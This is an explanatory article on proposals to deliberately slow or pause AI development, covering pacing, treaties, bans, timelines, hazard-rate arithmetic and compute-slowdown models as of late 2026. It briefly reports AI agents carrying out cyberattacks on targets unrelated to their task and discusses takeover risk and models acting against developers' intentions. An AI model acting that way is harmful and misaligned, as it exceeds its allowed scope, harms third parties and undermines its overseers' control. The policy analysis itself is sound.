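# Slowing technological progress on purpose, and how it would change the arrival of transformative AI

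## What slowing technology on purpose means

Slowing technology on purpose means acting so that a technology arrives later, or more gradually, than it otherwise would. Governments can do this through laws and treaties, companies through their own research plans, and scientists by choosing not to do certain work. Most current proposals concern artificial intelligence, especially *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Advocates want time to make such systems safe and to let institutions adapt. Critics reply that slowing AI also delays its benefits, that less careful rivals may take the lead, and that the slowdown may not last. A smaller debate concerns slowing technology as a whole.

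### Pause, pacing, ban and differential development

A *pause* is a period in which a stated kind of development stops completely. Other activity can continue, so a pause on improving models still lets a company sell access to the models it already has. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in mid-2026, includes a pause of that kind. Companies would have to spend all their *compute* (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) on serving outside customers, which would leave none for training. The group concedes that this would not stop all progress, since engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models and companies might stockpile training data before the pause.

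*Pacing* limits how fast AI capability rises without stopping it. One of the milder proposals would reserve, for example, 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. AI Futures Project uses "pacing" more loosely, to include a temporary pause. The narrower sense is more useful because stopping and slowing affect danger differently.

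A permanent *ban* has no end date. Its supporters think the technology should not exist at all, whereas supporters of a pause expect development to resume, either on a set date or once some condition is met. The line can blur in practice, since a pause that lasts until scientists agree the technology is safe becomes a ban if they never agree. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects international green-lighting to be harder to set up, because countries would probably have to share algorithms and other secrets to judge each other's systems. A treaty that only halts development avoids that problem at first, but leaves open how the halt would end.

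*Differential technological development*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, means influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Its supporters want to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that, for example, a broad vaccine exists before anyone can engineer the virus. This can involve slowing something down, but it doesn't have to. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, includes a rule that moves compute from customers to safety research and leaves capability research untouched. Under that rule, every milestone arrives on its original date, with more protection in place.

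### What slows down, and where

A *general slowdown* is slower progress across all technology, whether from smaller research budgets, fewer scientists or stricter rules everywhere. It delays new medicines and new weapons, along with the research that would make either safer. Slowing only AI lets other fields continue, so vaccines or computer security can improve in the meantime. But scientists in other fields now use AI in their work, so their progress would slow somewhat too.

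Slowing development also differs from slowing release. The *frontier* consists of the most capable AI models, some of which never reach the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays analyst Peter Wildeford's point that companies hold unreleased models stronger than their public ones, and that the recent acceleration in AI progress shows up only when those internal models are counted. A regulator who delayed only public release would keep new models away from criminals and ordinary customers for a while, but the company could still use them to help build their successors.

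For this reason, AI Futures Project's pause explicitly covers internal models. Another of its options would go further by letting companies use a model for AI research only some months after it finished training, perhaps nine. The public would then probably get each model before companies used it to develop the next one, which reverses the usual order. The group thinks this would help society respond.

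### Timelines and the inputs behind them

An *AI timeline* is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when a stated level of AI will arrive. People often quote only the median, the date the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. Two forecasters with the same median can disagree widely about the chance of arrival next year, and that early part of the distribution may matter most for safety planning.

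A timeline also depends on an assumption about policy, which forecasters do not always state. AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that it had been unclear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had assumed none. Its forecasts now describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This kind of forecast is more useful for judging a slowdown because it gives a baseline for measuring the delay. Comparing a pause with a forecast that already allows for one would understate the delay it causes.

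Four inputs drive the progress that these forecasts extrapolate:

- Compute. By one estimate that Gan cites, the amount used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.
- *Algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that get the same capability from less compute.
- Human researchers, who find those methods and choose which experiments to run.
- AI's own research work. When AI speeds up the research that produces the next, more capable AI, the process is *recursive self-improvement*.

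Some forecasters would add training data, which the AI Futures Project assumes in its model will keep pace with algorithms. The inputs differ in how easily a government can limit them. Carlsmith points out that frontier AI needs large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives regulators something physical to control. Algorithmic research is harder to monitor or prevent. As algorithms improve, any compute that escapes the limits can do more, so the limits may become less effective over time.

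### Where things stand in December 2026

The largest recent change is in how much AI contributes to AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) describes an 11-week study, conducted between August and October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, compute and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

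The direction of this finding seems more certain than its size. The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

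On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's newest forecast, that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

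A much larger panel expects a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave 2047.

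The same survey included a question about AI's impact rather than its ability, which is closer to the idea of transformative AI. On average, experts gave a 24 percent chance that by 2040 AI will be as important as agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it will be as important as the rise of humans.

Differences in definition cannot explain a gap of more than twenty years, because the expert-beating AI that Lifland and colleagues describe is at least as capable as the survey's AGI. Timing explains some of the gap, since the survey closed half a year before METR's assessment came out. The recent forecasting record also counts against the later dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. In the survey, for example,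 the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

None of this establishes 2027 as the date. Fast progress on software doesn't show when AI will be able to do every other kind of office work, and Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Their biggest source was METR's assessment, which they had not expected. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speedup that large from AI less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one forecaster's median for fully automated software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three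 months. Because these dates change so quickly, it seems safer to tie a slowdown to a measured level of capability than to a calendar year.

### Hazard rate, state risk and step risk

Whether slowing makes the world safer depends partly on whether danger comes from the passing of time or from progress itself. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. An old boiler gives the idea. Suppose its hazard of breaking down is 0.01 a month: if it still works today, it has about a 1 percent chance of failing within the month. Hazards add up over time, so after a year the cumulative hazard H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability P that the boiler has failed by then is

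P = 1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percent. The answer is slightly below 12 percent because a boiler that failed in March cannot fail for the first time in June. Over longer periods the correction becomes large. After ten years H is 1.2, which cannot be a probability, and the formula gives 70 percent.

Gan uses the same formula for AI, and also runs it backwards to get a hazard from a probability. AI Futures Project's worked example has a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover during a full-speed *takeoff period* of 18 months. The takeoff period is the time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, or nearly 0.08 a month if spread evenly.

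*State risk* is danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. A patient with a weakened artery faces a state risk, because the artery may burst in any month it goes untreated. *Step risk* is the danger of moving to a new level of technology, however long the move takes. Surgery to repair the artery carries a step risk, because the patient may die during the operation, and waiting a year does not change the odds unless surgeons get better. The distinction appears to originate in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to a reference entry on EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

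AI may carry both state risk and step risk. In Gan's model, state risk comes from operating the current AI model. The longer that model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Pacing spreads the training of the same new models over more months, which adds state risk but leaves step risk unchanged. During a pause there is no step risk, but state risk continues.

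Slowing AI can therefore raise the total danger if nothing useful happens in the extra time. As an invented example, suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month and the step hazard of the whole takeoff period is 0.5. At full speed, over 18 months, the total hazard H is 0.68 and the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent. Stretching the period to 36 months raises H to 0.86 and the probability to 58 percent. If safety research during the added months halves the step hazard, H falls to 0.61 and the probability to 46 percent.

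Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers unrelated to AI, such as asteroids and nuclear war. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares these with the risk from superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. On its assumptions, a one-year delay cuts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by about 1 percent and adds only 0.0001 percent of natural risk. Including the risk from nuclear war, about 1 in 1,000 per century, does not change the balance. The argument depends mostly on the 1 percent figure, which assumes that people use the year well. The comparison also covers only risks that build up with time, so it leaves out dangers from other new technologies, such as engineered pandemics.

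### What decides whether slowing is worthwhile

A limit on one input may cause little delay if the others keep growing, and halving a company's research compute may not double the time it takes to reach the next milestone.

The delay may not last. AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would take about a year to catch up, which roughly limits how much delay one country can gain by acting alone. Unused chips and ideas may also pile up during a pause and allow a fast catch-up afterwards.

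How people use a delay may matter more than how long it lasts. Gan's results depend heavily on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. If the research is productive, a short delay greatly reduces the danger, but the same reduction could take years if the research is weak.

Slowing down also has drawbacks. Carlsmith, who favours building the ability to slow down, notes that people alive today would wait longer for the benefits of safe superintelligence, that international controls may concentrate power, and that careless restraint could give authoritarian governments an advantage. Gan's model gives figures for both the services that customers lose and the risk of catastrophe, but it does not convert one into the other, which anyone deciding whether to slow down has to do somehow.

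## Proposals to slow or pause, from months to decades

Proposals for deliberately slowing technology call for slowdowns lasting from two weeks to many centuries. A slowdown's length is a poor guide to its effect, because a two-week wait that binds every company could matter more than a six-month pause that nobody observes. Much of the effect depends on who would have the authority to impose the slowdown and what would end it.

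### Technology in general

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made an influential early case for halting some technologies in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which Wired magazine ran in April 2000. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Their products might one day copy themselves, and a small group might be able to make them without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. He proposed "relinquishment", in which humanity would give up developing the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, stop looking for the knowledge behind them. Inspectors would verify this much as they verify arms treaties, and scientists would swear an ethical oath. Joy did not say who would decide which knowledge was dangerous. He also gave no end date, which makes relinquishment closer to a permanent ban on parts of some fields than to a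 pause.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop people from doing harm in secret, no global body can solve the hardest problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that, for almost any weapon, somebody would be willing to use it.

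Bostrom thinks a general halt to technology is unrealistic and would mean giving up too much, though readers sometimes take "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" as a call for one. He sees more use in delaying particular dangerous inventions. For the general problem, he looks mainly to much more effective policing and global governance, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could use both. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true.

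The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed the longest wait, which they call the "long reflection". In Ord's version, set out in *The Precipice* (2020), humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level, and only then take its time to work out what kind of future is best. People would put off irreversible choices, such as settling other star systems or permanently fixing one set of values. Ordinary life and much research could continue. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that many centuries of this would be worthwhile, but he doubts that it will happen and treats it as an ideal to approximate. Neither philosopher names an authority that would run the long reflection or decide when it was over.

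The long reflection is something to do after escaping danger, rather than a way to escape it, because a wait this long is safe only if the background danger is tiny. Even a hazard rate of 0.001 a year adds up to 0.5 over five centuries, which means a 39 percent chance of catastrophe.

### The first calls to slow AI

Until late 2022, few people who feared that AI could cause human extinction argued publicly for slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022), who works at the research group AI Impacts, found this odd because researchers had spent more than a decade on the enormously ambitious project of trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI as too ambitious. She argued that the first guess about whether to try should be "a strong 'probably'". Slowing, as she used the term, included cutting funding for AI in general, moving people from risky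 research to safer work, and halting some kinds of system until there is strong confidence in their safety. She did not propose a law or say how long a slowdown should last.

Much of the essay is about objections to slowing down. One is that careful companies and countries would slow down first and leave the field to reckless ones. Another is that no one can coordinate the whole world. Some people argued that slowing down would antagonise AI developers whose goodwill matters for safety, or that it would gain only a few years. Others thought fast progress was safer, because safety research may work best just before dangerous AI arrives. If so, the best plan would be to get close quickly and then stop.

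Grace replies that societies commonly restrain technology. They have held back human cloning, nuclear energy and a good deal of medical research, often without a treaty. People also avoid things they know would hurt them, such as eating sand, without any authority coordinating them. Building an AI system that would probably destroy its builder is no more profitable than building a useless machine. She also thinks people in this debate treat every obstacle to slowing AI as absolute, when a rule that misses some projects still slows the others and a temporary delay can last years.

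The reply about self-interest depends on how well the builders understand the danger. Grace concedes that they may be wrong about it, or may expect the harm to come long after the profits. A company is in roughly this situation if it thinks its own system is safe and its competitor's is not.

The idea reached a mass audience three months later, in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter proposed that companies use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company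 that July. No major company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

Besides lacking force, the letter would have been hard to apply. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not have told which new systems the pause covered. The letter also set the pause at six months without making its end depend on whether anyone had finished the safety rules.

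The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit large training runs. It would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Existing AI services would stay available. The halt would have no fixed end date and would last until development could go ahead without a serious risk of extinction, war or catastrophic misuse, which could easily take decades. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but concede that better algorithms would weaken it and that the political will does not exist.

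### Plan A: a ten-year delay by treaty

The most detailed schedule for a slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, year by year, and does not predict that they will. Without intervention, superintelligence arrives in the scenario in 2030. A deal between the United States and China moves it to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the stages:

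- In the late 2020s, several alarming jumps in AI capability persuade the US president to propose joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The two countries locate nearly all AI chips and move them into data centres that both can inspect.
- In the early 2030s, existing companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting systems.
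- In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the most gifted humans. Large numbers of these systems, confined to guarded data centres, work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend.
- Around 2040, once people are very confident that the systems are aligned, they give them final control over a few matters such as nuclear weapons. Development of superintelligence follows soon after.

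Plan A therefore slows development first and pauses it later. Accounts differ on how long the pause would last. Alexander writes of spending about ten years at the human-genius level, but the dates in the same essay leave only about five. Semafor describes a pause of a couple of years. A decade fits the whole delay better than the pause alone. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's six authors, told Axios in *First look* that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

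The planners chose ten years over fifty because they expect a longer delay to fail. Treaties weaken over time. As Alexander notes, the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last major US–Russian limits on nuclear weapons expired in 2026. The planners also assume that each side hides about 1.5 percent of its chips, and calculate that a secret project of that size would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until a dangerous system might run on equipment that a university could own. Alexander adds a reason that the main scenario leaves out. A longer delay exposes the world to more risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and at some point that risk outweighs the remaining risk from AI.

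These arguments apply to the period before people can trust their AI systems. Once they can, Alexander sees little reason to hurry and would accept waiting until 2100 if the systems advised it. The scenario also sketches a much longer shutdown, called Plan S, as a serious alternative.

The plan's obvious weakness is political. Semafor's reporter thought it read a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside greed and rivalry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a fair defence of a plan, but it means forecasters should not treat 2040 as a likely date.

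### Pacing the frontier

A milder idea gained far more support in 2026. In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" AI research done by AI systems. It asked for the ability to slow this research, without specifying a speed, date or trigger, so people who wanted a halt next year could sign it along with people who expected never to need one.

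In September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for wanting slower progress. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach safety researchers much, but now believed an extra year or two would be valuable.

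Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with help from governments because some such agreements are legally difficult. Third, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. The first step would make it possible to check compliance with a limit on speed, but only the second and third could set one, and the essay gives no figure for either.

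Other executives responded warmly. Musk posted "Dario is right," and OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the idea into an outline for US legislation. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a release, and could also block training. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The remaining two principles concern speed directly:

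- A waiting period would have to pass before a company used a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, citing Reuters, gives the proposed length as 60 to 90 days.
- Models that reached certain levels of capability could not go further without matching improvements in safety and security. This block has no fixed length and would end when the safeguards caught up.

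Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But a capability threshold that blocks training would pause any company that reaches it without adequate safeguards. His disagreement with supporters of a pause is therefore partly about the default. Amodei would let development continue unless a company fails a test, while MIRI would stop it until somebody shows that it is safe.

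The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has tried to make pacing more precise and less costly. Under its proposal, the government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, either bringing existing AI to more users or making further automation safer. The restriction would apply only while the research stayed above the threshold and the safeguards stayed inadequate. IFP notes that even "paced" research might improve AI much faster than today's research does.

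IFP's plan can appeal to people who doubt the danger, because they lose little if they turn out to be right. Its 23 recommendations are all preparatory, and several would speed AI up. They include at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre and research on ways to verify agreements, but also more electricity and easier construction of data centres. IFP argues that without preparation, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres. Nobody has yet set the thresholds, which is the difficult part. IFP also asks how long policymakers would have to act if capabilities keep growing exponentially. When it was writing, outside tests had found no recent acceleration as of August, but METR's October assessment of Anthropic did find one, which makes the question more pressing.

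Critics who favour stronger limits have attacked both the author and the content of Amodei's plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the legislation, including Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, but calls the safety standard Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wants development to stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where going somewhat slower does not help a driver who cannot see the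 edge.

The analogy is strong if the danger lies in a single step that nobody can see coming. It is weaker if developers get warnings along the way, as Amodei believes they do, because a slower driver has more time to notice the warnings and brake.

### A ban in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any listed "precursor" trait, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A later Congress could repeal the law, which by itself would not bind developers abroad.

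The bill's scope depends on its list of precursors. A ban on superintelligence alone would restrict nothing that companies sell today, but Reason argues that the listed traits would make current AI illegal. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. It would prohibit roughly the same activity that Amodei's waiting period would delay.

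### What companies and governments have adopted

Most of the measures in force by early December 2026 concern inspection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in November, announced agreements with four outside assessors, each with a limited scope. Neither arrangement lets the evaluators stop or delay a training run. Both can still affect speed indirectly, since a company may take more care if it knows outsiders will describe its failures.

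AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines apply to safety procedures and do not limit capability or the pace of research. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit the speed of development either.

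The only measures that slow frontier development directly are Anthropic's own. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists them:

- Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next generation of models, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.
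- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.
- It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve. The pause keeps new models from the public but not from Anthropic's own researchers.

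It is easy to overestimate how much time these steps add. During the 14 days, researchers can still use older models to improve the next one, and can use the new model for safety work. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is six model generations away once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and less if researchers used the waits for other work. The six-week delay is more substantial. Amodei wrote that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company that delays by six weeks could therefore lose its lead, but the industry's next milestone might not be delayed at all, because a competitor may reach it first.

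Anthropic also calls these steps experiments, and no outside body can enforce them. Its share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to seriously harm the company, though share prices move for many reasons.

### The case against slowing at all

President Trump rejected the September proposals within days, mainly because of international competition. He said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*) and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Signing the Accord two weeks later was consistent with this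 position, since the Accord asks for safety procedures but does not limit how fast companies can go. Vice President JD Vance had made the argument more fully at a summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that the AI future "will be won by building" and not by hand-wringing about safety.

The argument from competition is strongest against one country slowing down alone. It is weaker against Plan A or MIRI's treaty, under which China would also slow down, unless the agreement fails or China cheats.

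Some opponents would reject a slowdown even if every country observed it. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and described deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. This argument holds only if getting AI sooner would save more lives than the haste would put at risk. Andreessen could assume so because he regards fears of AI killing people as superstition.

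Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the six-month letter for a different reason. He accepted rules for products that reach the public, but saw no point in regulating research, and said that calls to delay it smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". That distinction was easier to defend in 2023. Since then, models have caused security incidents during internal testing, which a rule that applied only to products would not have covered.

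### What the public and AI researchers want

Most Americans favor caution in polls, partly because of how the questions are worded. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 percent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. The question mentions a benefit of going slower, but not new medicines or competition with China.

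In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025, 64 percent wanted no "superhuman" AI until developers had proved it safe and controllable, or wanted none ever, while 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on such AI. The 64 percent combines people who would accept a conditional halt with people who want a permanent ban, so it doesn't measure support for either alone.

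AI researchers are more evenly divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower than the current speed, 27 percent the current speed, and 38 percent faster. They answered in late 2023, before the acceleration of 2026, so the "current speed" they had in mind was much slower than today's. Someone who wanted somewhat faster progress then might well think progress is too fast now. The 1,300 signatures on the employees' statement suggest such a shift, but they come from people who chose to sign, so they can't show what the typical researcher thinks.

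## How limits on AI development move its arrival date

Nearly every proposal to slow AI limits something that companies use to improve their models, usually compute. The delay depends on how much progress relies on that input and on how well other inputs can substitute for it. Researchers have modelled both for compute, but they disagree about how far AI can speed up its own development without more chips.

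### From slower compute growth to later milestones

The simplest model comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. It measures capability by the *time horizon* that METR tracks, which is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50 percent success doubled about every seven months. The model relates the horizon, Y, to training compute, C:

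Y = F(AC)

A stands for the quality of the algorithms. If better methods double A, a company needs only half the compute to reach the same time horizon. F is whatever function turns "effective compute" (compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) into a time horizon.

Algorithms improve according to an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

E is the compute a company uses for experiments, λ is how strongly research responds to more experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate, but it falls as A rises because the easy ideas are gone. In the long run the two effects balance, and A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If E stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each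 year.

If training and experimental compute grow together, the two equations combine into one:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. As long as γ stays constant, capability growth is proportional to compute growth, so slowing compute growth by half also slows capability growth by half.

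For example, METR measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours in spring 2026, and a working month of about 160 hours is 5.7 doublings away. With a doubling every seven months, that would take 40 months. If compute grew at half its former rate, each doubling would take 14 months and the wait would be 80 months. If the model also included human researchers, and companies kept hiring at the usual rate while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50.

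To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models that share algorithms but differ in compute, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which come in several sizes. If γ is constant, the points on a logarithmic plot of horizon against compute should lie on straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95 percent after a correction for the Llama models having trained on the same amount of text regardless of size.

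The fit is good, but it covers only two model families, and the lines flatten somewhat at the top. The horizons for Qwen are inferred from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The test also covers only the link from compute to capability. The proportional result requires that better algorithms depend on experimental compute as well, which this test cannot show.

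Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its computing budget, which grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Under this forecast, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80 percent reliability on those tasks takes seven years longer than the old trend implies, while reaching 50 percent on one-week tasks takes only about two years longer. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the test is real, so that extra compute helps less and less, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

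This slowdown comes from cost, not policy, but the equation works the same way whatever the cause. A limit on buying chips might still take a while to affect the largest models. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, notes that companies whose total compute grows more slowly could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their compute for training.

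### Research that AI does itself

The equation for algorithmic progress does not include labour, so the model rules out a software-only speed-up, in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecasts apply only until such a speed-up begins.

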